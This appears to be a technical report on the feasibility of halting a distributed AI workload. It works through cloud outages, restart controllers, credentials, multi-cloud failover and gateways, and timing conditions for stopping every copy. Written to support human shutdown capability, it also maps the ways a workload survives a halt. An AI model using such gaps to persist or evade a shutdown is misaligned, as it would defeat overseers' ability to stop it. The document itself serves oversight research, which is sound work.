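Some systems also restore their own settings. During an Azure incident on September 30, 2026, network gateways automatically reconnected using their last known good configurations, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*. Such a system, like ByteDance's training software, might repair an error that an operator introduced to stop a program.

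She can use this mechanism too, because in Azure Front Door a configuration that passes every stage becomes the new last known good one. If a stop passed every stage, a later automatic rollback would restore the stopped state. Until then, she would have to turn off rollback for the workload while leaving it on for other customers.

Another option is a feature flag, a setting that turns part of a program on or off. AWS's *Implement change* says engineers can use one to turn off a faulty feature without reinstalling the old version. However, AWS teams send flags through the same stages as new software. A flag that stops the model would work quickly only if the owners had given it a faster route in advance.

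### Emergency paths

AWS can shorten the waits for an urgent change, but the change must still go through every stage, and some of the company's most senior engineers must review it first. Microsoft can send a change to all of Azure at the same time, for instance to fix an extremely serious security flaw, but it says such exceptions are very rare.

An emergency path that reaches every cell at once is fast, but it brings back the single point of failure that cells were meant to remove. Cloudflare had an outage of this kind on December 5, 2025. According to Cloudflare (2025), its engineers were trying to disable an internal testing tool that had no effect on customers' traffic, and they used a kill switch that sends changes to the whole network without a staged rollout.

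Cloudflare engineers used a kill switch to disable a rule at 08:47 UTC, and the change had reached every server by 08:48. They had used the switch successfully before, but never on this type of rule. The software skipped the rule correctly, then hit an error when it looked for the rule's results. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors until 09:12, when engineers finished reversing the change.

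A provider can therefore send a kill switch worldwide in about a minute. An error might not matter much if it were confined to the workload someone wants to stop, but this kill switch ran in software that many other customers depended on.

Google has a "red button" for turning off part of a service. On June 12, 2025, a faulty policy record spread worldwide within seconds and crashed a program that checks customers' quotas. Google had released the program's new code region by region two weeks earlier, but the part that failed never ran during that rollout, according to the company's report, quoted by Willison (2025). Cyber Security News reported that engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed the red button within 40. So even a prepared off switch can take time to deploy. Congdon (2025) argues in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* that a change made globally is always much riskier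 than the same change made gradually.

Cloudflare and Microsoft have since restricted their fast paths. By spring 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback, and its new system can also handle the kind of flag that failed in December. On October 9, 2025, Microsoft staff cleaning up faulty customer records bypassed the staged process for Azure Front Door and disrupted service, mainly in Europe and Africa. Tiwari and colleagues report that the company has changed its tools and procedures to prevent such bypasses, even for internal maintenance. These changes make accidents less likely, but they could leave an operator without a quick way to send a stop command everywhere.

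Engineers also need to be able to log in during an emergency. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own products, so a network-wide outage could lock out the people trying to fix it. The company built backup access for 18 important services and tested it with more than 200 staff on April 7, 2026. An operator would need similar backup access if a halt might disable her own login system.

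A compromise is to prepare a command that stops only the named workload, send it to one cell, and check the result before sending it to the others. With a five-minute check, the workload would run five minutes longer in eight of the nine cells, but if the command damaged other customers' work, it would do so in only one cell.

### Stopping one customer's workload

Cells make it easier to stop one customer's workload without harming others. AWS recommends giving the router an override table, which can send a customer to a specific cell, for instance to quarantine them. The operator could move a dangerous workload to an empty cell and then shut that cell down. Some customers already pay for their own cell, which the operator could shut down without moving anything.

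Suppose the workload runs in two of the nine cells and shares both with other customers. Shutting down both cells would stop it quickly but cut off about 22% of all customers. Moving the workload first would spare the other customers, but it would keep running during the move.

In AWS's outline of the move, engineers copy the customer's data to the new cell, make the new copy the official one, redirect requests to it, and only then delete the old data. If the operator shuts down the new cell before engineers delete the old data, the old cell still holds a copy. An agent already running there could also continue until somebody stopped it.

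Removing individual customers has its own risks. Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage on February 20, 2026, to a change meant to automate the removal of customers' network addresses, which staff had done by hand.

The operator also needs an accurate record of which cells hold the workload. A very large customer may occupy several cells, and a cell in one zone may have a standby copy in another. Some routers keep a table that lists every customer's cell, which she can simply read. Others calculate the cell from the customer's ID:

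cell number = hash(customer ID) mod k

The hash function turns the ID into a large number, and "mod k" means the remainder after dividing that number by the number of cells. If the owners add a tenth cell to the existing nine, a customer stays in the same cell only if dividing by 9 and by 10 leaves the same remainder. This happens for 9 out of every 90 numbers, so 90% of customers would move, and a list saved before the change would show the wrong cell for most of them. Other formulas move far fewer customers, but the operator would still need the current number of cells and any entries in the override table.

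## Shared services that whole clouds depend on

Separate regions, like separate cells, contain a fault only if they share nothing that can fail. AWS tells customers that a disruption in one region will not cause a related failure in another. This has mostly held for physical damage. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the drone strikes in the Gulf did more damage than AWS's regional services could withstand. Regions elsewhere kept working. But regions share some software, and in October 2025 a fault in Northern Virginia kept some customers from signing in to manage their machines in other regions.

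A shared service might let an operator stop a workload in every region from one place, but it might also fail during a halt and leave her unable to stop anything.

### Why regions share services

Some records have to be the same everywhere. A company with machines in several regions wants one list of employees and permissions, so that it only has to remove a dismissed employee once. No two customers can use the same web address, so one system has to check each new name. Google's quota settings apply worldwide, so every region needs a current copy. Microsoft's Azure Front Door needs each customer's settings at all of its sites because a visitor may arrive at any of them.

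Providers often keep the master copy of a shared service's data in one control plane and send copies to data planes around the world. AWS's identity service, IAM, has to approve every operation in AWS. Its one control plane for all commercial regions is in Northern Virginia. Each region checks requests against its own read-only copy of the permissions, so it can keep approving them if Northern Virginia fails.

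This design protects against losing the master copy, but not against an error in it. *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, gives the example of servers in ten countries with independent power and networks. If they all take their settings from the same source and those settings are wrong, all ten sites can fail together.

### Where AWS runs its global services

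AWS publishes a list of services whose control planes don't exist separately in each region:

| Service | What customers manage with it | Control plane |
|---|---|---|
| IAM | Users, credentials and permissions | Northern Virginia |
| Organizations | Rules that apply to a group of accounts | Northern Virginia |
| Account Management | Account details | Northern Virginia |
| Route 53 | Public and private DNS names | Northern Virginia |
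| CloudFront | Delivery of web content from sites near users | Northern Virginia |
| WAF and Shield Advanced | Protection of websites against attacks | Northern Virginia |
| Application Recovery Controller | On/off switches for traffic | Oregon |
| Global Accelerator | Fixed addresses that lead to several regions | Oregon |
| Network Manager | Private networks across regions | Oregon |

Some ordinary operations in other regions also depend on Northern Virginia. Creating a load balancer, a managed database or the control plane of a Kubernetes cluster requires new DNS records, which only Route 53's control plane can add. S3, the storage service, depends on Northern Virginia to create and delete buckets, which hold customers' files, and to change their access policies or replication settings.

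Suppose an AI model's weights are in a bucket in the West region of the example. If Northern Virginia fails, an operator may be unable to block access by changing the bucket's policy, or to turn off copying to another region. Programs that already have permission could still read the weights.

Revoking credentials has the same weakness. AWS's *Appendix A* explains that existing users can still sign in and act when IAM's control plane fails, but changes to users and permissions may not work. If the operator had planned to revoke a restart controller's permission to launch machines, the controller would keep that permission until IAM's control plane recovered.

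At least 11 of the 18 large outages since 2011 on AWS's list of published summaries occurred in Northern Virginia. The most recent outage on the list began on October 19, 2025.

### A DNS record goes blank

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage that began in the software that manages DNS for the database DynamoDB. DynamoDB runs behind a very large number of load balancers, and this software constantly updates the DNS records that point to them. A program called the planner periodically writes a new plan listing which load balancers should receive traffic. Three programs called enactors, each in a different zone, apply the plans to Route 53. They work independently so that the loss of one zone doesn't stop the updates.

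Late on October 19, two of the enactors interfered with each other:

```
1. Enactor A checks that its plan is newer than the current one, then gets delayed
2. The planner writes many newer plans
3. Enactor B applies the newest plan and starts to clean up old ones
4. Enactor A, still working, overwrites DynamoDB's main record with its old plan
5. Enactor B deletes that plan because it is so old
6. DynamoDB's main record in the region is now empty
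```

Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which program acts first. Enactor A had checked the age of its plan only once, at the start, and that check was out of date by the time it wrote the record. The deletion also left every enactor unable to apply another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

From 11:48 PM Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's Northern Virginia address got no answer. Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the DNS records by 2:25 AM. Customers could connect again as stored DNS answers expired over the next 15 minutes.

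### Launches fail while existing machines run

Customers had trouble launching virtual machines for much longer, until 1:50 PM. AWS manages its physical servers with a program that holds a lease on each one and renews it by checking the server's state every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so they failed while it was unreachable, and the leases gradually expired.

The virtual machines on those servers kept running normally, because the lease covered only AWS's ability to manage a server. But AWS doesn't start new machines on a server without a lease, so customers who tried to launch one got an error about insufficient capacity. A lease meant to stop a workload would have to control whether existing machines keep running.

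When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew the leases on all the servers at once. The work took so long that renewals timed out and went back into the queue, and the program stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 AM, engineers began limiting new work and restarting some of the management hosts, and by 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

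New machines then started without a working network connection because the system that sends out network settings had a large backlog. The system caught up at 10:36 AM, and engineers lifted the last limits on launches a little over three hours later.

The expired leases probably blocked stop commands as well. AWS writes that a server needed a new lease before any virtual machine on it could change state, and it mentions shutdowns and reboots among the changes the lease tracks. Suppose the example's East region is Northern Virginia. At 2 AM, an operator could probably have deleted the 600 replicas in Central and West if she could sign in, but her commands to delete East's 300 might have had no effect for hours. She could still have logged in to the machines and killed the programs there, but Kubernetes would have restarted them.

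### Health checks remove working machines

The backlog of network settings also disrupted Network Load Balancer, an AWS service that distributes connections within a region. Its health-check system started using new machines before their network settings had arrived. The checks these machines ran alternated between failing and passing, even when the load balancers and the customers' machines were healthy, so working capacity kept dropping out of DNS and coming back.

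The constant switching overloaded the health-check system, which triggered automatic failover between zones and took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 AM, engineers disabled automatic failover for Network Load Balancer, which brought back all the healthy capacity and stopped the connection errors. They turned failover back on at 2:09 PM.

Meanwhile, the failed health checks had caused software to shut down some of the machines behind Lambda, which runs customers' short programs. AWS had trouble replacing them, so Lambda was short of capacity until 11:27 AM. Automatic repair can shrink a workload when it can delete machines but can't create replacements. An operator could do the same on purpose by blocking launches of new machines for a workload and then deleting its existing ones.

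### Effects outside Northern Virginia

Some customers, including those who used their account's main credential, could not sign in to AWS's management website in other regions until 1:25 AM. Redshift, AWS's analytics database, looked up users' groups through IAM in Northern Virginia because of what AWS calls a defect. As a result, customers in every region who signed in to Redshift with IAM credentials could not run queries for about an hour and a half. Those who used accounts stored in Redshift itself were unaffected.

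DynamoDB tables with copies in several regions stayed available outside Northern Virginia, although changes to and from that region arrived late. AWS's support website moved to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because a program that checks accounts was returning invalid answers. AWS had prepared for that program to stop responding but not for it to return invalid answers.

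After the outage, AWS turned off the planner and the enactors in every region until it could fix the race condition. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

### Google's policy checks

The Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025, began with the faulty policy record described in the section on cells. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's incident report, explains why the outage affected so much. Customers and programs send requests to Google Cloud through its APIs, and a program called Service Control checks whether each one is authorized and within quota. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads policies from a regional database. The faulty record reached all of these databases, so Service Control crashed in every region.

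Requests to the APIs then failed around the world. According to GitLab's *Incident Review*, GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost its website-hosting feature because the files were in Google's storage, and it had trouble starting new machines for customers' jobs. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because its status system was also down.

Machines that were already running were much less affected. According to Google's report, as cited by BTW Media, the main failure did not directly affect existing infrastructure and streaming. One customer, Converlens (2025), reported that its servers and databases stayed up and its engineers could still reach them.

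Recovery took longest in Google's large Iowa region, up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. As copies of Service Control restarted there, they all read from the same database at once and overloaded it, so Google had to slow the restarts.

### Azure Front Door

Azure Front Door failed worldwide on October 29, 2025. Tiwari and colleagues explain that two versions of the control plane had produced incompatible records while handling a sequence of changes to customers' settings. The staged release passed every health check because the fault only took effect later, during a cleanup task. By then the records had reached every site and become the "last known good" version, so an automatic rollback could have restored the same fault. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) quotes Microsoft's first review, which gave a somewhat different explanation, that a software defect had let the change bypass the safety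 checks.

On each affected server, the program that manages settings crashed and took down the programs that serve traffic. Reloading hundreds of thousands of settings took about four and a half hours, and Microsoft declared the outage over after more than eight hours.

ThousandEyes found that requests were failing at Front Door's own sites, before reaching customers' servers. Those servers were still running, and Microsoft suggested that customers send visitors to them directly. Azure's management website also depended on Front Door and was hard to reach until engineers moved it to another route. In the meantime, Microsoft told customers in status messages to use command-line tools.

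At 17:30 UTC, Microsoft blocked all changes to customers' Front Door settings, and it didn't allow them again until November 5. For that week, an operator who had planned to cut users off from a workload by changing those settings would have needed another way to do it.

| Outage | Shared part that failed | What stopped | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | DNS records for a database in Northern Virginia | New machines in the region, and some sign-ins and queries elsewhere | Existing virtual machines |
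| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy records copied worldwide | Requests to Google's APIs | Most existing machines |
| Azure, October 2025 | Customer settings copied worldwide | Websites and sign-ins that used Front Door | The servers behind it |

A shared component can also fail within a single region and disrupt an AI service. On September 29, 2026, customers of Azure's OpenAI service in Sweden had failed or slow requests for almost six hours. Microsoft traced the problem to a program that looks up account information for each request. Traffic to the program rose to about 20 times its normal level, and the program could no longer connect to its database. Its health check required that connection, so Azure kept restarting copies that were otherwise working. Microsoft stopped the restarts by removing the requirement.

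The fault was in the lookup program, so the models may have stayed loaded throughout. Some customers' requests could also run in other regions, depending on the service type they had chosen.

### Why a frozen workload keeps running

These outages suggest that if someone tried to halt the 900-replica service by disabling a control plane, the replicas would keep answering requests, as in the earlier example. The workload could shrink but not grow or move to new machines.

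It would shrink slowly. Suppose that each chip fails once a year on average, as in Google's training simulations, and that each replica needs eight chips. If nobody replaced the broken ones, a region with 300 replicas would lose

300 × 8 / 365 ≈ 6.6 replicas per day

At that rate, about half of them would still be running after a month. The real decline might be slower, because many faults go away when the program restarts. No provider would leave its control plane broken for a month anyway. AWS's launch problems lasted 14 hours, and the restart controllers could have rented machines again as soon as the problems ended.

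A failed control plane can also block the command to stop. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) describes the clearest example, a separate Google outage on May 19 and 20, 2025. It began with Spot machines, which customers rent cheaply on the condition that Google can take them back at any time. A faulty configuration change left many of these machines stuck partway through shutting down. The backlog overloaded the control plane, which also handles requests to create, modify and delete ordinary machines.

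In Iowa and Northern Virginia, the median time for such a request rose from seconds to minutes, and the slowest requests took hours. Google listed problems shutting down machines in 21 regions. Machines already running were unaffected. The outage lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. At its worst, an operator could have sent 300 delete commands and waited hours for the last to take effect.

A halt could itself cause a smaller version of this problem, since deleting hundreds of machines at once puts a load on the control plane. It would make sense to delete the most dangerous copies first and to check each machine instead of assuming that the command worked.

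### Waiting for credentials to expire

Programs often use temporary credentials, which they must renew through the identity system. If renewal stopped, these credentials would expire one by one. Suppose each of the 900 replicas has a six-hour credential, and the renewals are spread evenly over time. If the identity system failed at noon, 150 replicas would lose their credentials every hour, and the last would lose its at 6 p.m.

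A program may keep running after it loses a credential. A loaded model might keep answering requests, and a training run might continue until its next checkpoint, just as they might when a database loses its majority. But an agent would fail the next time it had to read a file or call another service.

Redshift provides the only direct evidence from these outages that expiring credentials can take a workload down. When the credentials of a machine in a Redshift cluster expire without being renewed, software replaces the machine. During the October 2025 outage, the software could not launch replacements, so some clusters were stuck partway through the process and could not answer queries. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 AM on October 21, more than a day after the outage began.

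This happened only because two things failed together. If launches had been working, Redshift would have replaced the machines and kept running. Anyone relying on expiring credentials to halt a workload would therefore have to block replacements too, and accept that different parts of it would stop hours apart.

The effect also depends on which part of the identity system fails. If only IAM's control plane goes down, each region continues to approve requests, and the AWS service that issues temporary credentials continues to renew them, but the operator can no longer revoke anything. To make the credentials expire, she would also have to disable the identity system's regional copies, but those copies also approve her own commands to delete machines.

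### The cost of breaking a shared service

Disabling a shared service to stop one workload would also disrupt many other customers. During the AWS outage, callers to companies that use Amazon's call-center service heard busy tones or silence. The Azure outage disrupted systems at Starbucks and Dairy Queen, and the Google outage interrupted ticket and payment processing at Ventrata's customers. Hospitals, banks and emergency services use the same clouds. A government might accept such harm for a few hours if a workload were dangerous enough, but these outages would not have stopped the workload.

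The harm would also affect the people carrying out the halt. Between them, the three outages cut customers off from management websites, sign-in systems, support and status notices. An operator would need all of these to find and delete the remaining copies.

Providers also repair such faults quickly. Engineers at both Google and AWS found the cause within an hour. If an outsider caused the failure, the provider's staff would be working to undo it from the first alarm. A provider that wanted to stop the workload would have much better tools for doing so.

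The weak points also change after every large outage. Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that requests go through if a check breaks down, and to copy policies worldwide in stages. Tiwari and colleagues report that Front Door's servers can now keep serving traffic with older settings if the managing program crashes. Microsoft has also moved some of its critical services to a separate set of servers that run on day-old settings.

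AWS reduced one dependency on its Northern Virginia region five weeks after the outage there. *Amazon Route 53 announces accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* (AWS, 2025) describes an option that uses a copy of the records in Oregon and should let customers change DNS records again within 60 minutes if the region fails. The option is free, but customers have to turn it on, as The Stack noted, and it doesn't cover private DNS names.

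Some dependencies remain. On November 15, 2026, network problems in Northern Virginia again disrupted sign-ins through one of AWS's identity services, according to outages.live's *AWS* (2026). But a halt plan that relied on breaking a particular service could be obsolete within months, and nobody could test it without causing an outage.

### Using shared services while they work

Shared services are much more useful to an operator when they work. With AWS Organizations, a company can set one rule that forbids some or all of its accounts to launch machines in any commercial region. The rule affects only those accounts. Each region enforces the rule from its own copy, so it stays in force if Northern Virginia later fails. Nobody could then easily remove it until the control plane recovered.

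The operator should therefore set the rule before deleting the replicas. The rule doesn't stop machines already running or prevent Kubernetes from starting programs on them. It also has to exempt the credentials she will use for the deletion. A workload with copies in AWS's Chinese or US government regions needs a separate rule there, because each group of regions has its own identity system, according to AWS's *Partitions*.

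A provider could similarly use quotas, by setting one customer's limit on new machines to zero. In June 2025, Google's system would have copied that change to every region within seconds. Once Google copies such changes in stages, this will take longer, unless the company keeps a faster route for emergencies.

The operator also has to prepare for the shared services to be down during a halt. AWS's *Reducing Control Plane Dependencies in US-EAST-1* advises customers on recovering from an outage, and most of its advice also applies to a halt. It recommends creating an emergency user with the necessary permissions in advance and locking the password and keys in a vault, since nobody may be able to create one during a failure. It also recommends that programs request temporary credentials from their own region instead of Northern Virginia, and that customers store any information they would otherwise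 have to request from a control plane. For a halt, that would include the list of machines to delete.

With these preparations, an operator could have signed in to Central and West during the October 2025 outage and deleted the replicas there. In East, she would still have had to wait for AWS to renew the leases on its servers, or log in to the 300 machines and stop the programs herself.

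## Workloads spread over several providers

Companies that want to survive the failure of a whole cloud provider place copies of a workload with two or more providers, since a fault such as a bad policy record at Google does not spread to AWS. Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data center reliability, points out that Google Cloud and Azure both had outages across many regions in 2025. Customers who had planned to move to another region of the same cloud probably had downtime anyway. A second provider also makes a workload harder to halt, because it adds machines and credentials that the first provider's tools cannot reach. For example, an AWS rule against launching machines has no effect on Google Cloud.

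### Two clouds, a cold copy or a hybrid

A company can run the same service on two clouds at once and send users to both. A cheaper option is to keep a cold copy, which means using the backup and restore strategy with the files on a second cloud. In an article for the security company NCC Group, *In Plain Sight*, Wade (2026) estimates that recovery on another cloud or on private machines often takes hours, with much of the work done by hand.

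A hybrid deployment combines rented cloud machines with the company's own. Uber uses one when it rents extra machines during a failover. No cloud provider can switch off the part of a hybrid workload that runs in the owner's building. In a survey by the technology publisher Foundry, 38% of respondents preferred a hybrid cloud for AI, up from 29% in 2022, and 14% preferred several public clouds.

Wade advises companies to keep some backups offline, which can make it difficult to block access to a cold copy. No command can reach a disk in a locked cabinet, so somebody would have to know the disk exists and collect it.

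### How a workload moves between clouds

Cloud providers have no formal agreements to take over each other's customers during an outage, according to Network Computing, so customers have to build the failover themselves. Containers solve part of the problem by packaging a program with most of the software it needs. Every large cloud offers Kubernetes to run them, so similar Kubernetes records can start the same program on either cloud. The customer also has to copy the data in advance. A scheduler that belongs to neither provider can then divide the work between them, as the Reflection AI gateway did when it spread sandboxes over two clouds.

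The parts around the container, such as identity systems, networks, stored passwords and security policies, are harder to move. APMdigest lists these among the things that remain tied to one cloud. The owner therefore needs separate credentials on the second cloud, which an operator has to revoke separately. Wade also recommends keeping the machine-readable description of the servers outside the provider. If the first provider locked the owner's account, the owner could still use that description to rebuild the service elsewhere.

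Companies that use AI models without running them can switch providers through a gateway, a program that passes each request to a model and tries another if the first one fails:

```
for each provider on the list:
    send the request
    if a valid answer arrives within 10 seconds: return it
return an error
```

The fallback list may contain the same model on two clouds or models from different developers. BoundaryML (2025), which makes software for AI developers, advises its audience to try OpenAI if Anthropic fails. Halting one developer's model has still worked if users then get answers from another developer's model.

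If an agent's gateway can switch models, its harness can take the next step with a second model. Stopping the first model would then interrupt the agent for only about ten seconds, so to halt the agent, an operator has to stop the harness too.

### What one provider can stop

Suppose provider A hosts East and Central, which together have 600 of the 900 replicas, and provider B hosts West, which has the other 300. Demand is at its peak of 600 replicas.

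| Who acts | Replicas stopped | Replicas left | Share of peak demand they can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 600 | 300 | Half |
| Provider B | 300 | 600 | All |
| The owner, on both | 900 | 0 | None |

If only provider B halts its part of the workload, users may notice nothing. If provider A receives a shutdown order, it can delete its 600 replicas, revoke the credentials it issued, lock the stored weights and set the owner's quota to zero. Its records would then correctly show that no copy is running on its own systems.

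But the health checks detect only that East and Central have stopped responding. With the standard DNS settings described earlier, most users move to West by about 14:03. A scheduler that covers both clouds counts 300 replicas instead of 900 and requests 600 more machines from provider B. To provider B, the request looks like it comes from a customer having an outage elsewhere or a busy day. If provider B has 40 suitable machines free, the service soon has 340 replicas.

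Provider A cannot see any of this. It may have records of encrypted traffic between its machines and provider B's addresses, but those records would not show how many replicas West has or whether they are still running.

The scheduler can add those 40 replicas only if its database can still record new assignments. In the earlier layout, East and Central each hold two of the five voting copies and West holds one. Shutting down provider A removes the four copies in East and Central, so the scheduler cannot record new assignments and West stays at 300. With only two providers, losing the one with more votes stops writes, and if the votes are evenly split, losing either one does. An owner who wants the database to survive the loss of either provider therefore has to put a voting copy in a third place, such as its own office.

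A provider can sometimes affect the other cloud through a service that both halves of the workload share. If the owner keeps its DNS records with provider A, deleting them would cut off most of West's users too, though the 300 replicas would keep running. If the owner's staff sign in to provider B through provider A's identity system, suspending that system could lock them out of West. The owner, the only party that could stop the remaining replicas, might then be unable to do so. Wade warns that losing an identity system can make even a healthy backup site unreachable.

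### Why AI developers use several clouds

The leading AI developers have spread their models over several clouds mainly to get enough machines and reach more customers. In October 2025, Anthropic attributed a large expansion on Google's TPUs to its "exponentially growing demand". When Anthropic (2026) announced a further expansion in April, it again gave demand as the main reason, but added that using several kinds of chips gives customers "greater resilience". By then, AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all sold access to Claude. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes the company scrambling for machines after demand took it by surprise.

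Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show that it buys computing from many suppliers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimum payments to the three largest cloud providers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds a series of deals with SpaceX, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, reports a deal with Volta.

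| Supplier | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Sean |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Sean |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To June 2033 | Sean |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Forlini |
| Volta | $10 billion | Six years | Stanciuc |

OpenAI sells through several clouds too. Microsoft announced in April 2026 that OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud, although they would normally appear on Azure first. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud. The day after the announcement, Amazon said it would sell OpenAI's models. In Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026), the head of AWS said customers had wanted this for a long time.

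Neither Microsoft's announcement nor Anthropic's from April 2026 mentions automatic failover between clouds. But copies that a developer places on several clouds for capacity can keep running when one cloud stops, just as copies placed there for safety can. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that decides which work runs on which chips and clouds. The software's stated aims are to reduce costs and dependence on any one supplier, but it could presumably also route work away from a cloud that had gone offline.

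The remaining clouds might not have room for all that work. Patience, a technology analyst, cites a November 2026 survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. Some of those limits came from the customers' own subscriptions, so the figure overstates the shortage of machines. But it suggests that Anthropic has much less spare capacity than the owners of the 900 replicas.

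A developer with enough money can buy more computing power. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, at much higher prices than it paid under its long-term contracts. This does not show that anyone could rent thousands of accelerators within an hour.

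The long-term contracts also make a halt expensive. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the machines. Sean estimates that these payments average about $34 billion a year, or roughly $93 million a day. A halt across those clouds would cut off the revenue that covers the payments without reducing the amount owed.

### What makes switching difficult

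Different accelerators need different versions of the software, and the owner has to test each one. A program built for NVIDIA's GPUs, for example, won't run on Google's TPUs without changes. InfoQ reported that in 2025 a fault in the TPU compiler degraded some of Claude Haiku 3.5's answers for almost two weeks. If a model has only run on one kind of chip, an operator trying to halt it can give priority to the clouds that offer that chip.

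An ordinary change can reach different cloud providers at different times. According to FAUN.dev, on September 4, 2025, Anthropic corrected a fault in how it routed Claude requests, but the correction was not complete on Google Cloud until September 16 and on AWS until September 18. A stop command could be much faster, since Anthropic was not responding to an emergency.

The cost of moving data depends mostly on how much there is. Suppose a provider charges 9 cents for each gigabyte that leaves its cloud and the connection carries 10 Gbit/s:

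| Data to move | Fee | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 1 TB | $90 | 13 minutes |
| Customer records, 10,000 TB | $900,000 | 93 days |

A company with large databases has to copy them to another provider long before an outage and keep the copies up to date. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, warns that using several clouds can double storage costs and add new points of failure. It considers the approach better suited to self-contained programs that synchronize little data. By that standard, a model that only answers requests is one of the easier workloads to spread.

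Many companies use more than one cloud, but far fewer may be able to switch between them. In Rapid7's *2025 SANS Multicloud Survey* (2025), 91% of the security professionals questioned used Azure and 86% used AWS, so at least 77% used both. They could still have run different programs on each. In the same survey, 63% named complexity as their main difficulty in securing several clouds. TFiR's *Hybrid Multicloud Complexity, Downtime Push Enterprises to Rethink HA and DR* reports on a survey of more than 250 IT leaders by SIOS, a company that sells failover software. Despite their precautions, 76% had an outage of more than ten minutes in the past year. None of these figures measures how many companies could move a workload to another provider.

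The law can also delay a switch. According to Wade, at least one insurer had backups outside the Gulf after the drone strikes there, but had to wait for the UAE's central bank to let it use them. All of these difficulties slow down an owner who still has to create a copy on another cloud, but they don't help an operator halt a workload that already has copies running there.

### Who can list every copy

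A provider has a list of the machines it rents out but may not know what runs on them. Large AI developers also have a commercial reason not to tell a provider about their other sites. Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic and also compete with it, and Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing about what these companies could learn from its computing needs.

Even a provider's list of its own sites can include capacity that belongs to other companies. Sean notes that Microsoft rents some of its GPU capacity. Anthropic plans to lease data centers that its partners will manage, so an order sent only to the well-known clouds could miss buildings where the model runs.

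The owner can compile a much better list from its contracts and invoices, its scheduler's records of where replicas run, and its storage logs of who has downloaded the weights. The list needs constant updating. A list of Anthropic's suppliers from July 2026 would have left out Volta. Patience reports that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda over a missed deadline, so a list from November might include sites that never open.

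Where a cloud provider runs a model as part of its own service, the developer may need that provider to list the replicas and confirm that they have all stopped. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through its cloud providers, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026).

When a workload includes agents, the customer also holds some of the information about it. The Decoder describes a service in which OpenAI's agents run inside a customer's own AWS environment and send their requests to a model on Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI might know which models the service uses, AWS might know where they run, and the customer might know what each agent is doing.

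The workload's owner is usually the only party that can stop every copy. It has an account or a contract with each provider, can set the number of copies to zero in a scheduler that covers all the providers, and can tell its own engineers not to restart anything. A government can order each provider to stop the copies it hosts, but it first needs to know which providers those are, and the owner is the obvious one to ask.

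At least one government has reportedly given an order directly to a workload's owner. Boost's *The AI kill switch problem nobody wants to talk about* refers to reports that Anthropic disabled access to some of its most advanced models after a US government order. Disabling access doesn't necessarily stop the replicas, so the models may have kept running.

If a developer has published a model's weights or a thief has copied them, the owner's list is also incomplete, because strangers may be running the model on accounts that the owner has never seen and cannot close.

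## Whether every region must be stopped at once

An operator doesn't have to stop every region at once if she first prevents the workload from restarting. She can then stop East, Central and West in any order and at any speed, because each region will stay down. If she leaves restarts enabled, she has to stop the regions almost simultaneously, and even then the halt may be only temporary.

### A timing condition

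Let W be the time between stopping the first site and stopping the last. Let d be the shortest time in which a surviving restart controller can bring a replacement into service:

d = time to react + time to get a machine and files + time to load the weights

W can be any length if restarts are disabled, but if they are enabled, the operator needs W < d and must leave no controller running outside the sites she stops. A controller left running could start replacements at any later time, even the next day.

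The value of d depends on how the replicas stopped. The last row below assumes that a scheduler takes one minute to react to the loss of a region:

| What happened | Reaction | Machine and files | Loading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes a replica but leaves its machine on | Seconds | Ready | 10 min | 10 min |
| A machine loses power | 6 min | Ready elsewhere in the region | 10 min | 16 min |
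| A region goes dark, and the new region has no weights | 1 min | 13 min | 10 min | 24 min |

The operator has to plan for the fastest case, here about ten minutes. If the owners' software loads the weights in one minute, d is also about one minute, and three people stopping three regions could easily take longer than that. The owners can measure d from their restart records. A standby copy that has already loaded the weights can take over without delay, so it belongs on the list of running copies.

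### One region after another

Suppose the operator leaves every controller on and deletes the replicas of one region at a time, ten minutes apart:

```
14:00  she deletes East's 300 replicas, and Kubernetes creates 300 new ones
14:10  East is answering users again, and she deletes Central's 300
14:20  Central is back, and she deletes West's 300
14:30  West is back, and she starts again with East
```

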